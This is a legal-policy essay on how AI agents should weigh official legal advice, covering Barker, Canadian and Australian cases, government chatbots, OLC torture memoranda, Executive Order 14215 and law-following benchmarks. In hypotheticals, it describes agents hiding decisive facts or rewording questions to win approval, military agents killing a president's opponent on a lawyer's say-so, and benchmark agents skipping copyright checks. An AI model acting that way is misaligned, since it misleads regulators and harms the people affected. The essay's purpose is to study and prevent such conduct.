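The American decision most generous to defendants who relied on official authority came out of the Watergate scandal. In 1971 E. Howard Hunt, a former CIA officer on the White House staff, recruited Bernard Barker and Eugenio Martinez to search the office of Dr. Lewis Fielding, Daniel Ellsberg's psychiatrist. Ellsberg had leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Hunt told Barker that he worked for an organisation with greater jurisdiction than the FBI and the CIA, and that the target was a traitor. The men forced their way in at night and spilled pills on the floor so that the police would blame drug addicts. The trial judge told the jury that a mistake about the legality of the search was no excuse, and the jury convicted both men of conspiring to violate Fielding's constitutional rights.

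The D.C. Circuit (1976) reversed the convictions in *United States v. Barker* and ordered a new trial. Judge Wilkey thought the defendants should have a defence if the facts made it reasonable to trust Hunt's authority and there was a plausible legal theory under which he could have had it. They knew him as a CIA man, he worked at the White House, and presidents had long claimed the power to order warrantless searches in cases involving foreign agents. Judge Merhige agreed with the result but preferred a narrower rule, close to the Model Penal Code's. He would require a statement of law from an official whose job includes interpreting, administering or enforcing the law in question.

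Judge Leventhal dissented, pointing out that Hunt had only an undefined position in the White House and no responsibility for interpreting the law on searches. In his view, the defence exists because a known official can be held accountable for a public statement, but Hunt had held a secret meeting to plan a burglary. Hunt's explanation that Supreme Court decisions had tied the FBI's hands should also have warned the men. When Martinez's CIA contact told him that Hunt no longer worked for the agency, Martinez assumed this was a cover story.

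Leventhal has the better argument on these facts, and courts have generally not followed *Barker*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Public Authority Defense*, an archived manual for prosecutors, suggests that *Barker* may have depended on the offence's unusual intent requirement. The manual also distinguishes two situations. If an official asks someone to commit what would otherwise be a crime, such as an undercover drug purchase, the official must actually have the power to authorise it. If an official wrongly says that an act is legal, the defence is entrapment by estoppel. Some courts accept apparent authority for that defence, including the federal appeals courts for the Fourth, Seventh and Eighth Circuits.

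Chin and colleagues argue that apparent authority should be enough for the defence when an official gives mistaken advice. They reason that no official has actual authority to permit a crime, so requiring actual authority would leave almost nobody with a defence. But an official can have the power to interpret a rule without the power to change it. The Corps of Engineers, for example, was responsible for administering the 1899 statute even though its reading was wrong. Their better argument is that ordinary people cannot tell which officials have authority. One federal appeals court added that even a trained lawyer may sometimes find this extraordinarily difficult.

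The argument applies less well to an AI agent, which can usually look up which office administers a statute before relying on its advice. A rule based on appearances would also be dangerous for agents that serve the government. If an impressive title and a mention of national security could make an illegal search count as lawful, an official like Hunt could recruit every copy of a security agency's agent. A standard for agents should therefore require that the office have the power to interpret the rule. It could make an exception where the agent checked and the official sources were misleading.

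### Canada and Australia

Canada calls its version of the defence "officially induced error". Chief Justice Lamer set it out in *R v Jorgensen* (1995), a case about a video shop owner charged with knowingly selling obscene films that Ontario's film review board had approved. The other judges acquitted the owner because prosecutors had not proved that he knew what made the films obscene. Lamer, writing alone, would have based his decision on the board's approval. He required the accused to show that they made a mistake about the law, or about law and fact together, that they considered the legal consequences, and that they relied on reasonable but wrong advice from an appropriate official.

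In Canada, an official is "appropriate" if a reasonable person in the accused's position would normally consider that official responsible for advice on the law in question. This test is more generous than the American rule. Ontario's board was a provincial body, and obscenity is a federal crime.

The Supreme Court of Canada adopted Lamer's test in *Lévis (City) v Tétreault* (2006), but the company that invoked it lost. The company had kept a vehicle on the road after the registration lapsed. An employee of Quebec's licensing agency had told the company to expect a renewal notice, but the notice never arrived because the address was incomplete. The Court held that the company had learned about the agency's office practice but had not asked what the law required. An AI agent could easily make the same mistake by treating "we usually accept these requests" as a statement that the requests are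 lawful.

When the defence succeeds in Canada, the court stays the proceedings, which stops the case without acquitting the accused. This would be a useful model for AI incidents because it records that the act was illegal but does not hold it against the person who asked.

In *Ostrowski v Palmer* (2004), a commercial lobster fisherman in Western Australia asked the fisheries department for a copy of the rules. The staff gave him documents that left out a regulation closing one area to him, and he fished there. The High Court, Australia's highest court, held that he had made a mistake of law, for which the state's criminal code gave him no defence. He also faced a mandatory penalty based on the value of his catch, which limited the sentencing court's power to be lenient.

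Palmer might have struggled in the Ninth Circuit too, because nobody affirmatively told him that the area was open, but the Australian decision did not depend on that. It left people in his position to hope for prosecutors' restraint, as Leventhal wanted to do with Barker and Martinez. Such discretion is of little help to an AI agent, because its developer needs to know in advance whether asking the regulator will count in the agent's favor.

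### Checks an agent can run

An agent can turn the five requirements into questions that it answers before it acts.

| Question | What the records agent does |
|---|---|
| Is the message authentic? | It finds the regulator's published address and confirms the answer there. |
| Does this office have power over this question? | It looks up which body administers the records rule, and whether another government's law also applies. |
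| Did the official know the awkward facts? | It states that the patient has not consented, that there is no emergency and that it would send the whole file. |
| Did the official clearly say that the act is permitted? | It asks for a direct answer in writing and doesn't treat silence or "that is up to you" as permission. |
| Does the answer cover this case? | It compares each new request with the facts it gave the regulator. |
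| Is the answer still good? | It checks for later rulings, amended guidance and a withdrawal before each release. |

The defence would fail if the message was forged, however convincing the forgery. Merhige wrote that the defence does not protect someone who reasonably but wrongly takes a stranger for an official. The reasonable-belief standard leads to the same result. Even if the regulator had sent the message, as the agent believed, its error would not have made the release lawful. The result holds even if it seems hard on the agent, because the defence rests on the state's responsibility for its own words, and here the state said nothing. For the same reason, advice from the hospital's own lawyers needs a separate test.

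Disclosure is the check an agent is most likely to fail unnoticed. An agent trained to finish tasks may learn that short, favourable questions get quick approvals. It can also put the same question to twenty officials in an afternoon and rely only on the most favourable answer. A standard should require the agent to log the full question, include the facts that count against approval, and tell each official about any earlier refusal.

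The protection ends when the person learns that the advice was wrong. In an example from Chin and colleagues, an official wrongly tells a probationer that she may own a gun. She has a defence for the time before she learns of the mistake, but she cannot keep the gun afterwards. For an agent, the protection should end when the correction becomes available to it, allowing a short time to update every copy. Otherwise a hospital could keep relying on a convenient ruling by never checking for a new one.

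### Answers from a government chatbot

Governments increasingly answer legal questions with software. In *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020), the legal scholars Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky studied this practice, including the US Internal Revenue Service's Interactive Tax Assistant, which asks taxpayers a series of questions online and then gives an answer. They found that such tools present complicated law as if it were simple and sometimes give answers that depart from the law, either for or against the taxpayer. Taxpayers generally cannot use those answers as a defence against penalties. Blank and Osofsky worry that this is unfair to people who can't afford a lawyer, since they are the most likely to rely on the free tool.

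New York City's MyCity chatbot, launched in 2023 to help business owners, shows how wrong such advice can be. In March 2024 the news organisation The Markup reported that the chatbot had told users that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers and that employers could take a share of their workers' tips. Both are illegal in the city. The city kept it running with stronger warnings. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut it down.

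If a café owner had taken her workers' tips because the chatbot said she could, the city would have a weak argument that a chatbot is not an official. The city published the chatbot under its own name to answer this kind of question, and the company in the Monongahela case relied on regulations rather than on a conversation with an officer. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument from a private company and held the airline responsible for its chatbot's false statement about refunds.

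The city's better arguments concern what information the chatbot had and whether the owner's trust was reasonable. A tool limited to fixed questions may never receive the decisive fact. A warning not to treat the answers as legal advice should make a careful person look further, at least when the answer is surprising or the stakes are high. But an agency should not be able to defeat the defence merely by adding a disclaimer to everything it publishes. If the owner described her situation fully and the chatbot gave a clear answer on a technical point, punishing her would be hard to reconcile with *Raley*, though no Supreme Court decision settles the question.

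An AI agent has a weaker claim than the café owner. It can read the tipping statute in the time it takes to question the chatbot, and the chatbot's agreement adds little if both run on similar models. An agent could also reword its question until the chatbot said yes.

By default, an agent should use a government chatbot to find the relevant rule or office, but not as authority for an act it cannot undo. An agency could change this by declaring that it will stand behind its chatbot's answers. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedures, took a step in that direction in 2022 when it advised agencies to consider when good-faith reliance on an automated tool should be a defence to a penalty, and to let users obtain a dated record of what the tool told them. With such a record, an investigator could at least establish what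 the agent asked and what answer it received.

### The regulator's answer

In the full-disclosure version of variant (d), the agent writes to the regulator's legal office at its published address. The statute makes this regulator responsible for interpreting the state's records rule. The agent explains that the patient's brother wants her entire file, that she has not consented, that she is not in danger and that nothing suggests he is involved in her care. It asks whether the rule allows the release, and an officer replies in writing that it does. The agent finds no contrary ruling or later guidance and sends the file. A year later, a court holds that the regulator was wrong.

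The agent meets all five requirements. According to the log, it held the file until the answer came, which is good evidence that it relied on the advice. Its reliance was also reasonable, because the rule does not expressly mention relatives and an officer with the relevant power had considered the exact facts. If the rule had included the words "never to relatives", a careful agent would have questioned the reply before acting on it.

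A drafter should treat this agent as having followed the law, because it asked the right body an honest question and obeyed the answer. The release was still unlawful, and the patient keeps any claim she has, because she lost her privacy and misled nobody. In *Raley*, the only party complaining was the state that had given the bad advice. The regulator's answer covers only the state rule, so if federal privacy law also forbade the release, the agent needed an answer from the federal authorities too.

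In the version without disclosure, the agent asks the same office, "May a hospital share records with a patient's family?" The officer replies, "Yes, family members may receive them." The officer is thinking of relatives who help look after a patient and whom the patient is happy to have informed. The agent sends the file to the brother.

This agent fails the second requirement because the officer did not know that the patient had not consented. It probably fails the third and fifth too, since a general remark about families did not clearly permit this release, and an agent that knew the missing fact had good reason to ask again. The investigator can test whether the omission mattered by sending the regulator the full facts and asking whether they would have changed its answer. If they would have, the agent's incomplete question caused the error. If not, the agent still lacked a proper basis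 for relying on the answer when it acted, but the regulator's guidance needs correcting as well.

The verdict is then the same as in variant (c), where the agent had no official answer and broke the law. The case is worse if the agent wrote in its log that "mentioning consent will delay approval", because it then knew that the fact was important and kept it from the officer. It would be hard to call that a mistake about the law.

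## Judging reliance on lawyers who serve the agent's principal

The regulator in variant (d) gained nothing from the release of the patient's file. A hospital's own lawyers work for the party that wants to act, and the hospital can replace them if it dislikes their answers. Courts therefore give a private lawyer's advice much less weight than a regulator's or a court's statement of the law. Government lawyers are harder to classify because they serve the officials who want to act, but some also have authority to decide what the law means for everyone who works under those officials.

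### Private counsel

Someone who breaks the law on a lawyer's advice has generally still broken it. In the 1949 case of the minister who advertised weddings, Maryland's highest court reasoned that if a lawyer's advice could exempt clients from punishment, it would outrank the law. Clients could in effect buy permission by asking one lawyer after another until one approved, and the least careful lawyers would attract the most business.

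Advice can still matter if the offence requires wilfulness, meaning that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. In *Williamson v. United States* (1908), prosecutors accused an Oregon congressman of scheming to obtain public timber land through false statements. The Supreme Court approved a jury instruction that a person has no wilful intent if he honestly seeks a lawyer's advice, discloses all the facts and follows the advice in good faith, even if the lawyer was wrong. The advice is evidence of what the client believed, but it does not make the act lawful.

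Suppose the hospital's lawyer, knowing all the facts, tells the records agent that it may send a patient's file to her brother. If the rule punishes only wilful violations, the agent has not committed one. If the rule forbids *knowingly* releasing a file without consent, the advice makes no difference, because the agent knew that it had no consent. If the advice did excuse the agent in that case, the hospital could protect any release by hiring an agreeable lawyer or by instructing a second AI system to approve whatever the first one asked.

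### How government lawyers bind the executive branch

The US Constitution requires the president to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. He must decide what the laws mean to do that, so his interpretations bind the people who work under him. According to Executive Functions' *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch*, the president usually leaves this task to the Attorney General, who by custom leaves it to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a small office in the Justice Department. The executive branch has more than 20,000 lawyers, and those in the agencies must accept OLC's reading of a law unless the Attorney General or the president overrules it.

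The Office of Legal Counsel's (OLC's) opinions settle disputes inside the government much as an appeal court's rulings do outside it. But OLC need not hear an opposing side, and the president can dismiss its head. In its memo on best practices, OLC acknowledges that its work includes helping the president achieve his objectives within the law. It also commits to giving advice "based on its best understanding of what the law requires", rather than an advocate's defence of what an agency wants. Clarke and Epps (2025), one of whom spent six years at OLC, note that scholars have not broadly surveyed the main tools the executive branch uses to shape constitutional law.

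Judges never see many of the questions the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) answers. A federal court can hear a case only if somebody has suffered a concrete injury and brings a claim. If the president tells prosecutors not to enforce a law against certain companies, those companies will not sue. People under secret surveillance do not know they have anything to sue about. This is one reason an agent cannot always rely on predicting what a court would decide.

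Criminal prosecution is also a weak check. The Justice Department would have to prosecute an official for doing what it had told him was legal, and he could invoke the defence available to people misled by the state. Jack Goldsmith, who headed OLC in 2003 and 2004, compared the office's power to the power to grant pardons in advance.

### The interrogation memoranda

In 2002 the CIA was holding Abu Zubaydah, whom it believed to be a senior leader of al-Qaeda, and wanted to question him more harshly. Federal law made torture outside the United States a crime, and defined torture as an act specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering. On 1 August Jay Bybee, the head of OLC, signed two memoranda on what this law allowed. His deputy John Yoo had done much of the drafting.

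The first memorandum, addressed to the White House counsel, gave a general reading of the law. Bybee wrote that physical pain was "severe" only if it was as intense as the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure or even death. He took this wording from unrelated statutes about emergency medical benefits. He added that the ban on torture might be unconstitutional if it interfered with interrogations the president had ordered in wartime, and that an interrogator might be able to plead necessity or self-defence.

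The second memorandum, which was secret, went to the CIA's acting general counsel and approved ten specific techniques. They included waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a cloth on a person's face to make him feel he is drowning. Bybee made this advice conditional on the facts the CIA had given him. The CIA's inspector general later found that interrogators had used more water, and used the technique more often, than the memorandum described. They waterboarded Abu Zubaydah at least 83 times that month. Under the rule for private counsel, advice about one set of facts would not protect conduct outside those facts.

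The first memorandum leaked to the press in June 2004, and Goldsmith withdrew it within weeks. His successor, Daniel Levin, issued a replacement in December that rejected Bybee's definition of severe pain and left out the argument about wartime power. But Levin wrote in a footnote that the office's earlier conclusions about the treatment of detainees would not have changed under the new reading. OLC approved waterboarding again in May 2005. In January 2009 President Obama told officials not to rely on the old interrogation opinions, and that April OLC formally withdrew the second memorandum.

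Congress had meanwhile passed the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005, which banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in US custody. It also gave a defence to US personnel prosecuted or sued over the interrogation of suspected foreign terrorists. The defence applies only if the practices were "officially authorized and determined to be lawful" at the time, the person did not know they were unlawful, and a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would not have known either. Good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice is one important factor in deciding what such an ordinary person would have known. In 2006 Congress extended the defence to certain war-crimes prosecutions over conduct going back to September 2001.

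Congress did not make a lawyer's memorandum a complete defence, so an interrogator whose lawyer had approved something obviously criminal could still be held liable. The defence also depends on what a person would have understood at the time, so withdrawing an opinion does not make people liable for having already relied on it.

In practice the protection was broader. Attorney General Eric Holder said in 2009 that his department would not prosecute anyone who had acted in good faith and within OLC's guidance. John Durham, a federal prosecutor, reviewed the CIA's treatment of 101 detainees, and the department closed the last of these cases in 2012 without charging anyone. A CIA contractor, David Passaro, went to prison for beating an Afghan detainee who later died, but no memorandum had approved the beating. The department's ethics office concluded that Yoo and Bybee had committed professional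 misconduct, but a senior official reduced that finding to poor judgement. The interrogators could cite the advice of the lawyers in their defence, who could in turn say that they had only given advice.

An AI agent that always deferred to OLC would have helped with these interrogations for as long as the second memorandum stood. People's actions were most of what eventually limited the programme. FBI agents objected to the methods and the FBI stopped taking part, somebody leaked the first memorandum, and a new head of OLC read it and thought it was wrong. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) point out in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* that government AI systems will not leak by default, because their developers will have to build them to keep secrets, and they expect officials to give such systems more of their most controversial work as a result.

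### Executive Order 14215

An executive order that President Trump signed on 18 February 2025 requires executive employees to treat the legal opinions of the president and the Attorney General as "controlling" in their official work (White House, 2025, section 7). They may not advance a contrary interpretation as the position of the United States without permission from the president or written permission from the Attorney General.

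Much of this restates the traditional arrangement. Executive Functions agrees, but objects to how the administration was using the authority. By its account, nearly every administration since President Ford's has accepted that the president's lawyers will sometimes tell him no, except possibly in the early George W. Bush years, when Bybee signed his memoranda. It describes the new administration as hiring lawyers for their loyalty, dismissing others and moving decisions from OLC to the White House. It notes that Trump's order on birthright citizenship contradicted an existing OLC opinion.

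The Democratic Party's national committees challenged section 7 because it might let the president control the Federal Election Commission (FEC), a bipartisan agency that enforces campaign-finance law. The FEC issues advisory opinions, and anyone who relies on one in good faith is safe from penalties. A president who could dictate those opinions would also decide who received that protection.

In June 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed *Democratic National Committee v. Trump* because nobody had yet applied the order to the FEC. The committees said they had already stopped asking the FEC for some guidance, but the court held that this was not a sufficient injury. Judge Ali added that the committees could return to court if circumstances changed, Newsday reported. The government's lawyer also conceded that section 7 of the order can take effect only through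 a formal legal opinion that indicates it is issued on behalf of the whole executive branch, not through a private message to an agency.

A related dispute reached the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees who have lost their jobs. Kornfield's *Trump administration moves to curtail appeals by fired workers* reports that an administrative judge sided with two immigration judges whom the Justice Department had dismissed. In September 2025 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded, in *The Merit Systems Protection Board's Authority to Adjudicate Constitutional Questions*, that the Board's judges must decide constitutional arguments that agencies raise. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the department then argued that this opinion was "binding legal advice within the Executive Branch" and that the Board had to follow it in the case. The department was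 a party to the dispute, and one of its own offices had written the opinion.

In March 2026, the Merit Systems Protection Board ruled in *Jackler and Jaroch Consolidation v. Department of Justice* (2026) that it could consider whether the Constitution prevented a job-protection law from applying to these particular judges, though it still could not strike down the law as a whole. Bloomberg Government's *Agency Judges' Job Protections Take Hit in Boost for Trump Power* reports that the Board ruled in favor of presidential power and that the judges appealed. Members of Congress warned in a brief supporting the judges that many other career employees could lose their protections on the same reasoning, according to *Federal Workforce Caucus Co-Chairs File Amicus Brief Defending Civil Service Protections*, from Senator Van Hollen's office. Those protections help human officials refuse unlawful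 orders.

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) completed an opinion on the Presidential Records Act on 1 April 2026 and includes it in its public list. Congress passed the Act in 1978, after Watergate, to make a president's official records public property and require their preservation. The Standing's *DOJ opinion declares Presidential Records Act unconstitutional* (2026) reports that OLC found the Act beyond Congress's powers and advised that Trump did not have to comply. Historians and the watchdog group American Oversight sued, Executive Functions reported. By 20 May, according to The Standing, a court had ordered the White House to comply.

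### The case for deference and the case against it

An AI agent that works for the executive branch could treat such opinions as settling what the law requires. An official could then get it to do something illegal by obtaining a memorandum that calls the act legal. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a president in 2032 who orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her election opponent. The agents hack his campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. If they defer to government lawyers, one compliant lawyer could convince them that the order is lawful. Even a memorandum showing only that the president is immune from prosecution could mislead a careless agent, although immunity prevents her punishment without making the killing lawful.

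A human official with the same memorandum might still hesitate because they fear being prosecuted later or because the order seems wrong. O'Keefe and colleagues see no reason to expect AI systems to hesitate in this way unless the law requires it. Rozenshtein, a law professor and one of those colleagues, told Executive Functions that AI of the next three to five years could massively increase the president's control of the executive branch. DiNapoli (2026) quotes his view that the "real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional." One practical constraint is that a president has needed thousands of people to act on his lawyers' advice.

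If the agent instead follows its own reading of the law, software overrides the officials legally authorised to interpret it. Voters can remove a president, and the Senate can question his nominee for Attorney General, but nobody elected the company that trained the agent. The agent may also misread the law, in which case every copy would refuse the same lawful order at once.

Suppose government lawyers approve 1,000 proposals, 20 of which are clearly illegal. An agent that checks every approval catches 18 of those 20 but also wrongly rejects 49 of the 980 lawful ones, or 5%. Nearly three-quarters of its refusals would then be mistakes, and officials would soon ignore its objections or replace it with a more obedient model.

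O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether the Constitution would permit Congress to require agents that sometimes reject the president's interpretation of the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments that it would, but they want the case to be airtight because the current Supreme Court is sympathetic to broad claims of executive power. They suggest that Congress could attach the requirement to the money it provides for government AI. That seems the most promising route because the president could still interpret the law and direct his human staff, but he would have no right to a particular kind of AI at public expense.

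If courts have the last word instead, one trial judge could steer every agent in the government, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect pressure on judges to grow as agents do more important work. But a lawyer at the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) is a greater worry, because that lawyer can steer just as many agents through a secret opinion that nobody outside the government can oppose. A trial judge hears both sides, usually gives public reasons and can be appealed.

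### Deferring unless the advice is manifestly wrong

Under the US Manual for Courts-Martial, a soldier may presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. A soldier who obeys an unlawful order has a defence unless he knew it was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. Congress used almost the same wording for this defence in the Detainee Treatment Act.

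Lieutenant William Calley failed this test after his soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers at My Lai in 1968. He said his captain had ordered the killings. In 1973 the Court of Military Appeals upheld his conviction for murdering 22 people, because anyone would know that killing unresisting villagers, including infants, is illegal.

Older American cases show that orders from the executive do not make an act lawful. In 1799 Congress authorised the navy to seize American ships only if they were sailing to French ports. The administration told captains to seize ships leaving those ports as well, and Captain George Little seized one. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held him liable for damages, though Chief Justice Marshall admitted that he had first been inclined to excuse a captain who followed instructions. The South Dakota Humanities Council describes a similar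 ruling from 1806 in *Trump Threatens Lawmakers with Execution for Defending the Law*. Colonel William Smith, charged over an expedition against Spain, claimed that the executive had approved it, and Justice Paterson held that even the president's approval would be no defence.

Calley and Little show the range of orders the military test covers. Ordinary people could see that Calley's orders were criminal, but Little's instructions differed from the statute by one preposition. An agent that defers unless advice is manifestly wrong would refuse Calley's orders and probably obey Little's. It would also wrongly refuse less often. In the example of 1,000 approvals, suppose this stricter threshold for refusal reduces wrongful refusals from 49 to 5, while the agent still catches 12 of the 20 illegal proposals. Then 12 of its 17 refusals would be right, but it would let through six more illegal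 acts than before.

The rule is weak because a legal memorandum can make an illegal order seem less obviously illegal. An interrogator in 2002 might have believed that nearly drowning a prisoner was torture until he learned that the Justice Department had studied the question and disagreed. The Detainee Treatment Act adds to this effect by treating the advice as evidence that an ordinary person would not have known the conduct was unlawful. That may be fair to an interrogator who cannot judge the legal argument, but it is a poor rule for an agent that can read the cited statutes, especially when the person giving the order also chose the lawyer.

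A better rule would have the agent assess the act before reading the memorandum. If the act would look clearly illegal to a competent lawyer, the agent should change its mind only if the memorandum contains a statute, ruling or fact that it had missed. The signatory's rank should not count. Investigators can check this afterwards by rerunning the agent with the same legal argument but no letterhead. If the agent now refuses, it was deferring to the office that issued the memorandum rather than to the argument.

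### Independent or published advice

Another option is to let the agent rely on government lawyers' opinions only when outsiders can challenge them. Bybee's first memorandum stood for 22 months while it was secret, then was withdrawn within weeks of becoming public. The opinion on presidential records was published the day after it was dated, and within two months a court had ordered compliance with the law. Publication allowed opponents to act before the matter was settled, though it did not make the opinion correct.

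A publication rule would not work for military and intelligence advice that must stay secret, and a government could still publish a bad opinion about a programme that nobody has standing to challenge. In secret cases, the agent could require a second opinion from lawyers whom the president cannot dismiss. But section 7 binds every executive employee to the president's reading, so a second opinion from inside the executive branch might add nothing. The reviewer would probably have to belong to Congress or the courts. O'Keefe and colleagues ask, but do not answer, which reforms of OLC are necessary to stop biased opinions from approving harmful uses of AI and which the Constitution would allow.

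The government's concession in the FEC case supports a smaller requirement that an agent could apply now. Section 7 works only through a formal opinion for the whole executive branch, so an agent should give no deference to a phone call, an aide's summary or a message that "legal has cleared this". It should ask for the opinion and confirm with OLC that it is genuine and still in force. A lawyer would then have to sign the reasoning and answer for it later, though this would not stop a determined president.

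### Refusing and referring the matter upward

The agent could also decline to act and send the question to someone more senior. This interferes less with the president's authority than it may seem, because the agent does not announce a rival interpretation of the law or stop anyone else from acting. A human official can still carry out the order, and would have the usual personal reasons to consider whether it is legal.

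Referral takes time, which matters if the agent is defending a network from an attack in progress, and it achieves little if the person at the top gave the order. For serious matters, the agent needs a route to someone outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee. O'Keefe and colleagues raise the possibility of designing government AI to report to Congress automatically in appropriate cases. To preserve this option, Congress would also have to ensure that enough human officials remain to receive the orders that agents refuse.

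The choice among these rules should depend on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. In an ordinary dispute over a grant condition or a filing deadline, the agent should defer to a genuine opinion unless it is manifestly wrong. When an act could kill, imprison or permanently injure someone, or destroy evidence, the agent should also require advice that outsiders have been able to test, and refer the matter if no such advice exists. A memorandum should never outweigh a court judgment that binds the agent's principal. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *The President's Duty To Obey Court Judgments*, an advocacy brief, argues that a president must comply with a final judgment even if he vehemently disagrees with it.

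### An order to delete the president's messages

Suppose that in April 2026 an AI agent manages the White House's electronic records. An aide tells it to delete a year of the president's official messages and attaches OLC's opinion that the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional. The agent confirms that the opinion is genuine and still in force.

The agent reads the Act as forbidding the deletion. It knows that presidents of both parties have worked under the Act for decades, and that in 1977 the Supreme Court upheld an earlier law that took control of President Nixon's papers. But that law concerned one former president, so the precedent does not completely settle the question. The opinion may well be wrong without being manifestly wrong, so an agent that applied only the military test might delete the messages.

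The opinion is public, but no court has yet considered it, and the lawyers who wrote it work for the president whose records are at stake. Deletion is permanent, while keeping the messages for a few more months would be almost no burden. The agent should therefore keep them, explain its reasons to the aide and the White House counsel, and notify the National Archives, which would eventually receive the records. If it deletes them and a court later upholds the Act, an investigator should find that it broke the law. OLC's opinion would help explain the agent's mistake, but the agent had no urgent reason to delete the messages before a judge ruled.

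## Scoring the mistake, correcting the agent and repairing the harm

Once an investigator has decided whether an agent followed the law, other people still have to act on the result. In the careful version of variant (b), where an impostor invents a convincing emergency, the patient wants to know whether the release was lawful and whether anyone owes her compensation. The developer needs to know how the agent will treat the next caller. A regulator may care most whether the hospital switched off its caller checks to save money.

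Investigators should give separate answers about the act, the agent's disposition (how it tends to decide) and the responsibility of the humans around it. The release may be unlawful even though the agent decided well and the hospital took every sensible precaution. When an agent submits a genuine consent form that it believes is forged, the act is lawful but nobody should trust the agent. If investigators give only one verdict, the hospital may cite the agent's good judgement as a reason not to pay the patient, or the developer may retrain a careful agent because the patient deserved compensation.

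### What current tests count as illegal

Researchers have begun to measure how often agents break the law, and they mostly score them by something close to the conduct standard. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models harmless-looking office requests that an agent could carry out either lawfully or unlawfully under EU law. The 600 requests, 60 written by hand and the rest generated as variations, covered data protection, copyright, competition, discrimination, consumer protection and scientific misconduct. The agents acted by calling software tools, and the researchers checked the settings in each call, such as which data to use, against a rubric based on the legislation. A run scored 0 if any setting was unlawful and 1 otherwise.

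The share of lawful runs ranged from 38.1% for Qwen3 14B to 55.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the margins of error are wide enough to make the ranking uncertain. The score does not measure what the agent believed. An agent also gets no credit for caution, because Lichkovski and colleagues discarded any run in which the agent did not call the necessary tool. A run would be discarded, for example, if the agent stopped to ask whether a customer had consented.

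In *Copyright-Bench*, published in July 2026, Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt asked agents to choose a photograph for a web page, a piece of merchandise or a presentation to investors. Half of the 200 photographs came from the US National Park Service and were free for anyone to use. The other half came from a commercial stock library. The researchers matched the two halves for content and quality and excluded visible watermarks, so an agent could reliably tell them apart only by reading the copyright notice in a file's metadata. They counted a violation whenever an agent chose a restricted photograph, regardless of what the agent believed about it.

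They tested 11 models and 176 people under four versions of the instructions. The table gives violation rates, averaged over the three tasks, for the people and for the models with the lowest and highest overall rates.

| Instructions | People | Claude 4.5 Opus | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of copyright | 36.3% | 38.3% | 50.0% |
| "Respect copyright" | 2.2% | 10.8% | 24.6% |
| Hurry | 35.8% | 40.4% | 54.2% |
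| Hurry, and don't worry about licences | 47.6% | 20.7% | 65.7% |

Half of the photographs were lawful to use, so an agent that chose blindly would comply about half the time, which matches Llama-4-Scout's 50.0%. A conduct score counts those lucky choices as compliance, even though an agent that never looks at the notice has done nothing to follow the law.

Hui and colleagues also read the records of 100 violations by three of the models. In about 45 of them, the agent never opened the metadata. Those agents did not know the photograph's status, so most had no false belief that could excuse them. In about 25, the agent read the notice but later lost track of it, or assumed that the user must already have bought the rights because the file was in the project folder. In about 10, it recognised the legal risk but put the user's instructions first. The remaining errors varied and included references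 to files that did not exist.

The assumption about the project folder is the most interesting for a standard based on beliefs, because an investigator might find it reasonable in some workplaces. Offices do keep licensed photographs in shared folders, and the researchers had licensed the ones in the test. But a notice naming a commercial library is a good reason to ask whether the photographs are licensed. The researchers call their reading exploratory, and it relied partly on the models' written reasoning.

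Scoring by conduct suits copyright better than most subjects. Under US law, a person can infringe a copyright without knowing it, and innocence mainly affects how much a court may award. A benchmark that used the same rule for a crime that requires knowledge would report violations where that crime had not occurred.

One way to learn more about the agent's disposition is to score the steps it took. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) points out that an agent's final response doesn't show whether it verified that it had authorisation, and introduces MAC-Bench, a test that scores the record of the agent's actions instead. Kolt and colleagues similarly suggest testing whether agents ask if a proposed action is legal and whether they notice the facts that matter. A record of the agent's actions shows what it checked, which is much of what an investigator needs to decide whether its belief was reasonable.

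### One agent with three scores

Suppose a hospital tests its records agent on 100 requests and an investigator sorts the results. All the agent's false beliefs are about facts, and none occur in the lawful runs.

| Result | Runs | Conduct | Reasonable belief | Honest belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful | 80 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Unlawful, on a reasonable false belief | 12 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
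| Unlawful, on an unreasonable false belief | 5 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Knowing violation | 3 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| **Score** | **100** | **80%** | **92%** | **97%** |

The choice of standard could determine whether anyone may use the agent. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that, in some high-stakes settings, the law should allow an agent to operate only if it reaches a minimum score on a test of law-following. If the minimum were 90%, this agent would fail under the conduct standard and pass under the other two. If a regulator set the minimum without specifying the standard, the developer could report 97%.

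Even under the right standard, an agent that knowingly breaks the law more often can rank higher. Suppose a second agent acts lawfully in 95 of 100 runs and knowingly breaks the law in the other five. It scores 95% on all three measures and ranks above the first agent under the reasonable-belief standard, despite having more knowing violations. The hospital should therefore ask for the four counts as well as the percentage, and set a separate limit on knowing violations.

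Checking that limit requires a large test. Three knowing violations in 100 runs are consistent with a true rate from about 0.6% to 8.5%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the hospital would need about 3,000 independent runs with no knowing violations.

The 80 lawful runs need examining too. If in six of them the agent sent a file on the basis of a form it believed was forged, and the form was in fact genuine, its conduct score would still be 80%, but its reasonable-belief score would fall to 86% and its honest-belief score to 91%.

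### Testing in pairs

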